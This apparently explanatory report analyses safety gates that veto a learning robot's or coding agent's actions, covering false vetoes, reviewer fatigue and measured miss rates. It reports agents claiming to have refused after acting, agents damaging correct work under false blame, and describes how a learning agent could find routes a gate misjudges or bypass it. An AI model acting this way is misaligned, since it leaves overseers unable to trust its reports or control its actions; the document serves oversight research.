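The hospital should also count the reward lost to false vetoes, because regret measured against the best policy the gate allows excludes that loss. This is simple for the robot, since each needless wait loses 1 unit of reward. The hospital should track how many proposals the gate blocks each week and keep separate error rates for unfamiliar cases, such as a newly opened ward. The robot makes most of its trips through old corridors, so an average over all trips could hide the gate's failures in new ones.

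### Symptoms of a failing gate

| Symptom | Likely failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops improving while the gate keeps blocking the same routes | False vetoes | Inspect the blocked routes |
| Vetoes become rarer but near misses don't | The robot has found routes that the gate misjudges | Inspect the routes it has started to favour |
| Vetoes stop altogether | The gate is broken, or actions bypass it | Send the gate a proposal known to be dangerous |
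| Vetoes stay frequent for months | The robot isn't learning from them | Run the robot without the gate in a simulator |
| Error rates are low on old test cases and high on new ones | The gate's training examples were too narrow | Test it in corridors left out of its training |
| Reviewers approve almost everything | Reviewers have stopped looking, or danger is very rare | Plant some dangerous proposals |

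A falling block rate is the easiest symptom to misread. Suppose the gate blocks 200 proposals in January and 50 in June. If near misses fall from 20 to 5 over the same period, the robot has probably become more careful, but if they stay at 20, it may have learned which dangerous routes the gate allows. The Road Runner blocker worked for 16 million frames before it failed, so inspections must continue as long as the robot is learning.

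Actions that never reach the gate don't appear in its records, as could have happened with the PocketOS deletion. The hospital can look for them by comparing the gate's log with the log from the robot's motors. Any movement without a matching approval is a failure, even if nobody was near the robot.

### How many safe trials are enough

The limit of about $3/n$ on the risk after $n$ safe passes comes from a short calculation. If the risk per trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without harm is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

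$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, if $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about $3/n$. After 300 safe trials, the risk could still be as high as 1%. Confirming that it is no higher than 1 in a million takes about 3 million safe trials, or 300 of the robot's deployments, which would take a single robot 300 years if each deployment lasts a year. One collision raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the hospital would then need 4.7 million trials.

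Testing this way on a real ward would also expose patients to the risk being tested. A robot with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 per trial would hit about 30 people in 3 million trials if nobody stopped the test.

The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. A learning robot keeps changing its routes, so trials from before its latest update aren't typical of its current behaviour. A simulator can run millions of trials between updates, but the bound then applies only to the simulator.

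Testing the gate by itself is more practical. An engineer can send it 300 dangerous proposals without letting the robot move. If it blocks them all, its miss rate on proposals of that kind is probably below 1%. The miss rate may be higher on other kinds, and a robot that learns will tend to find the dangerous proposals nobody thought to include.

### False vetoes when danger is rare

Suppose 1 proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, and the gate catches every dangerous proposal but also blocks 1% of safe ones. Over the robot's deployment, the gate makes about 101 vetoes:

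| Proposals | Number | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | 9,999 | about 100 |

In general, if a share $q$ of proposals is dangerous, the gate catches a share $r$ of those, and it blocks a share $f$ of safe ones, the share of vetoes that are correct is

$$\frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}$$

In this example, about 1% of vetoes are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-veto rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

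A gate can be worth having even if it makes a hundred false vetoes for each true one. Those false vetoes lose the hospital 100 units in deliveries, while blocking one short cut with a 1 in 1,000 collision risk saves 100 units on average. The gate therefore breaks even at that risk and comes out ahead if the risk is higher. The effect of so many false alarms on the people who check them is a bigger problem than the lost deliveries.

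### What rare dangers do to reviewers

About 99 in 100 of the robot's vetoes are unnecessary, so a nurse who reviews them soon learns that overruling them is nearly always right. A nurse who has to approve every proposal soon learns that approving is nearly always right, because only one in 10,000 is dangerous.

Psychologists have found that people searching X-rays and luggage scans miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% only because targets became rarer. In a simulated baggage test described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show the effect.

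People in these experiments mostly see the targets as clearly as before, but they want more evidence before reporting one. In several studies that Caruso and colleagues review, this happened only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. A nurse who approves short cuts gets such feedback all day, each time a delivery arrives safely.

Software developers face the same problem when a coding agent asks for permission before each command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests without paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

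Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic gate, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

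The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their review to the automatic gate would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People working on their own systems may be more careful than testers with nothing at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison. Even so, a human approval step that stops so little is hard to defend.

A reviewer's confidence does not show whether the review worked. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

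Planted cases can improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the other Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. When there were two possible targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A hospital that planted only collisions near doorways might therefore do little to improve a nurse's attention to the stairs.

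There is also evidence against relying on planted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not improve detection over having two people screen every case. A second reviewer may work just as well for a hospital, but would require twice the labour.

### Error rates from gates in use

Most current evidence about gates comes from language-model agents that companies have deployed. These agents may adjust within a task after a refusal, but their training has ended, so the results don't show how an agent would behave after months of learning which actions get through.

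Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for both stages of auto mode's gate. A quick filter flags actions that look suspicious, and a slower check with written reasoning reviews them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a similar gate in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not.

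| Gate and test | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, quick filter only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks, actions it examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% | 0.9% |

The slower check cut false vetoes to about a twentieth of the filter's rate but more than doubled the rate of misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the gate flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

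The two columns rest on very different amounts of data. Anthropic measured false vetoes on 10,000 real actions, but had only 52 real dangerous actions, of which the gate missed about nine. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. OpenAI measured its miss rate on synthetic examples because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It measured its false-veto rate on requests that users had approved.

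The ambiguous tasks are the best available test of a veto on unfamiliar cases. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 prompts that led to 253 actions with lasting effects. Of those actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the user's project without a check. Counting those, the miss rate was 81%. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were deliberately harder than normal traffic. A hospital that tested its gate only on ordinary days could likewise find that the gate missed far more when a new ward opened.

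These results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the gate. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it protects. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

Auto mode also uses its block count as an alarm. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and alerts the user. At a false-veto rate of 0.4%, 20 false vetoes would take about 5,000 actions, so a session that reaches 20 blocks sooner is worth reviewing. An agent that has learned to avoid the gate would never trigger this alarm.

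### Testing both errors together

A gate that blocks everything does well on a test with only dangerous cases. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks for language-model agents. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version differs in a single detail, such as a missing tool or conflicting records, that makes acting wrong. An agent scores only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

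The tasks ran in 42 simulated environments. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they should have left alone. Newer models may do better. The pair score alone isn't enough to compare models, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini, but held back correctly in 79.0% of cases, compared with Gemini's 65.4%. Opus's errors are preferable where a wrong action does irreparable harm.

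The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task only asked for information. In 115 runs, or 2.6%, an agent acted and then claimed to have refused. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The researchers caught such cases by checking the record of actions as well as the agent's final message. A hospital should likewise take its data from the robot's motors, not from the robot's own report.

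The AgentAbstain tasks test the agent's own judgement. The equivalent test for a gate plots both errors at every threshold, as Althoubi (2026) does in *Look Before You Leap* for simple checks on coding agents. One axis shows the share of actions that the gate admits and that have the intended effect. The other shows safety, which is 1 minus the share of admitted actions that fail silently, meaning they do the wrong thing without an error message. The designer sets a minimum level of safety, then picks the threshold that meets it and admits the most correct actions.

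Althoubi tested the checks on 9,930 shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer:

| What the gate checks | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, and whether the program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
| The same, plus options written out in full | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All options, letting unclear ones through | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |

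The last setting is never worth using, because the one above it catches just as much and blocks less. A designer could easily miss that without the full plot.

Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, so about 98% of the blocks at the 7.0% setting were correct. If only 1 command in 100 were invalid in practice, the formula above implies that 12% of blocks would be correct. Designers should recalculate this figure with their own base rate before deciding how many alarms a reviewer can handle.

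Althoubi also tested edits to program files. When a file had shifted by one line, edits that located their target by line number silently damaged the file in 99.1% of cases. A stricter method that refused unclear matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of single edits to altered files, while a looser method completed 98%. With one failure, the 95% upper bound on the stricter method's rate of silent mistakes is about 1 in 1,750, and that is optimistic because the trials reused the same edits. These checks also cover only whether an action will do what its wording describes, so they would not stop a valid command that deletes a company's database.

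### A gate for agents under false accusation

A gate can greatly reduce harm in a test that doesn't measure its false vetoes. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later fault. In each of 365 tasks, the work is correct but the agent can't get the facts that would prove it, so it should leave the work alone and ask for evidence. The worst of 14 models damaged the work in 60% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that removing the certificate's settings would take the site off its secure connection, but still removed them.

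Mao and colleagues then tried three remedies with two of the models. The first was a written rule that the agent must not undo verified work without new evidence it could check. The second was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again. The third used the same gate but activated it only when the agent's recent messages suggested it was giving in.

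| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| None | 41.89% |
| Written rule | 13.15% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.91% |
| Gate armed by warning signs | 10.82% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut damaging runs by about 72%. The written rule cut them by 69%, although an agent can ignore a rule. But every accusation in the test was false, so a gate that blocked all changes after an accusation would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations to measure how often the gate stops an agent from repairing a real fault.

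### Reviewing the decisions that matter most

The hospital can't ask a nurse to check 10,000 choices carefully, and asking for too many checks may let more dangerous actions through than asking for fewer. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 checks and then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further check, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of dangerous actions got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, the figure fell to 42%. This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet measured in people reviewing agents, though the results from Anthropic's testers are at least consistent with it.

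An earlier study offers a way to choose which decisions to check. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define how critical a moment $t$ is by how much reward the agent would lose, on average, if its next $n$ actions were random:

$$c(t,n) = E[\text{reward under its policy}] - E[\text{reward after } n \text{ random actions}]$$

A robot in a wide, empty corridor could make several random moves safely, but at the top of the stairs even one might be dangerous. Calculating $c$ requires simulating many futures, which is too slow while the agent is running. Grushin and colleagues therefore use a quick substitute, such as how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst, and work out beforehand how it relates to the true value. From this they derive a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take while its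 expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen limit.

In the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of decisions with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A reviewer who checked 5% of decisions at random would cover about 5% of the losses, so choosing decisions by margin made each check about nine times as useful. For the hospital, checking 5% would mean reviewing 500 choices per deployment.

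With this method, more than half of the losses still occur outside the reviewed decisions. The method also measures only what the agent's reward includes, so a hospital that keeps collisions out of the reward would have to base the margins on collision risk instead. Because the robot's preferences change as it learns, engineers would have to recheck the relation between the quick substitute and the true value after each major update.

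Current coding agents mostly select actions for review by type. In a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions that Trębacz and colleagues published, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. The automatic reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four, so only three reached a person. This greatly reduces how much people have to review, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer never sees harmful actions inside the restricted environment.

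A system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. So the hospital should measure the nurses' workload directly when it compares gates.

It should also reserve part of that workload for inspecting the random sample of allowed routes. A sample of 300 is far too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000, even if it contains no failures, but the inspections can reveal that the robot has learned to get around a gate.
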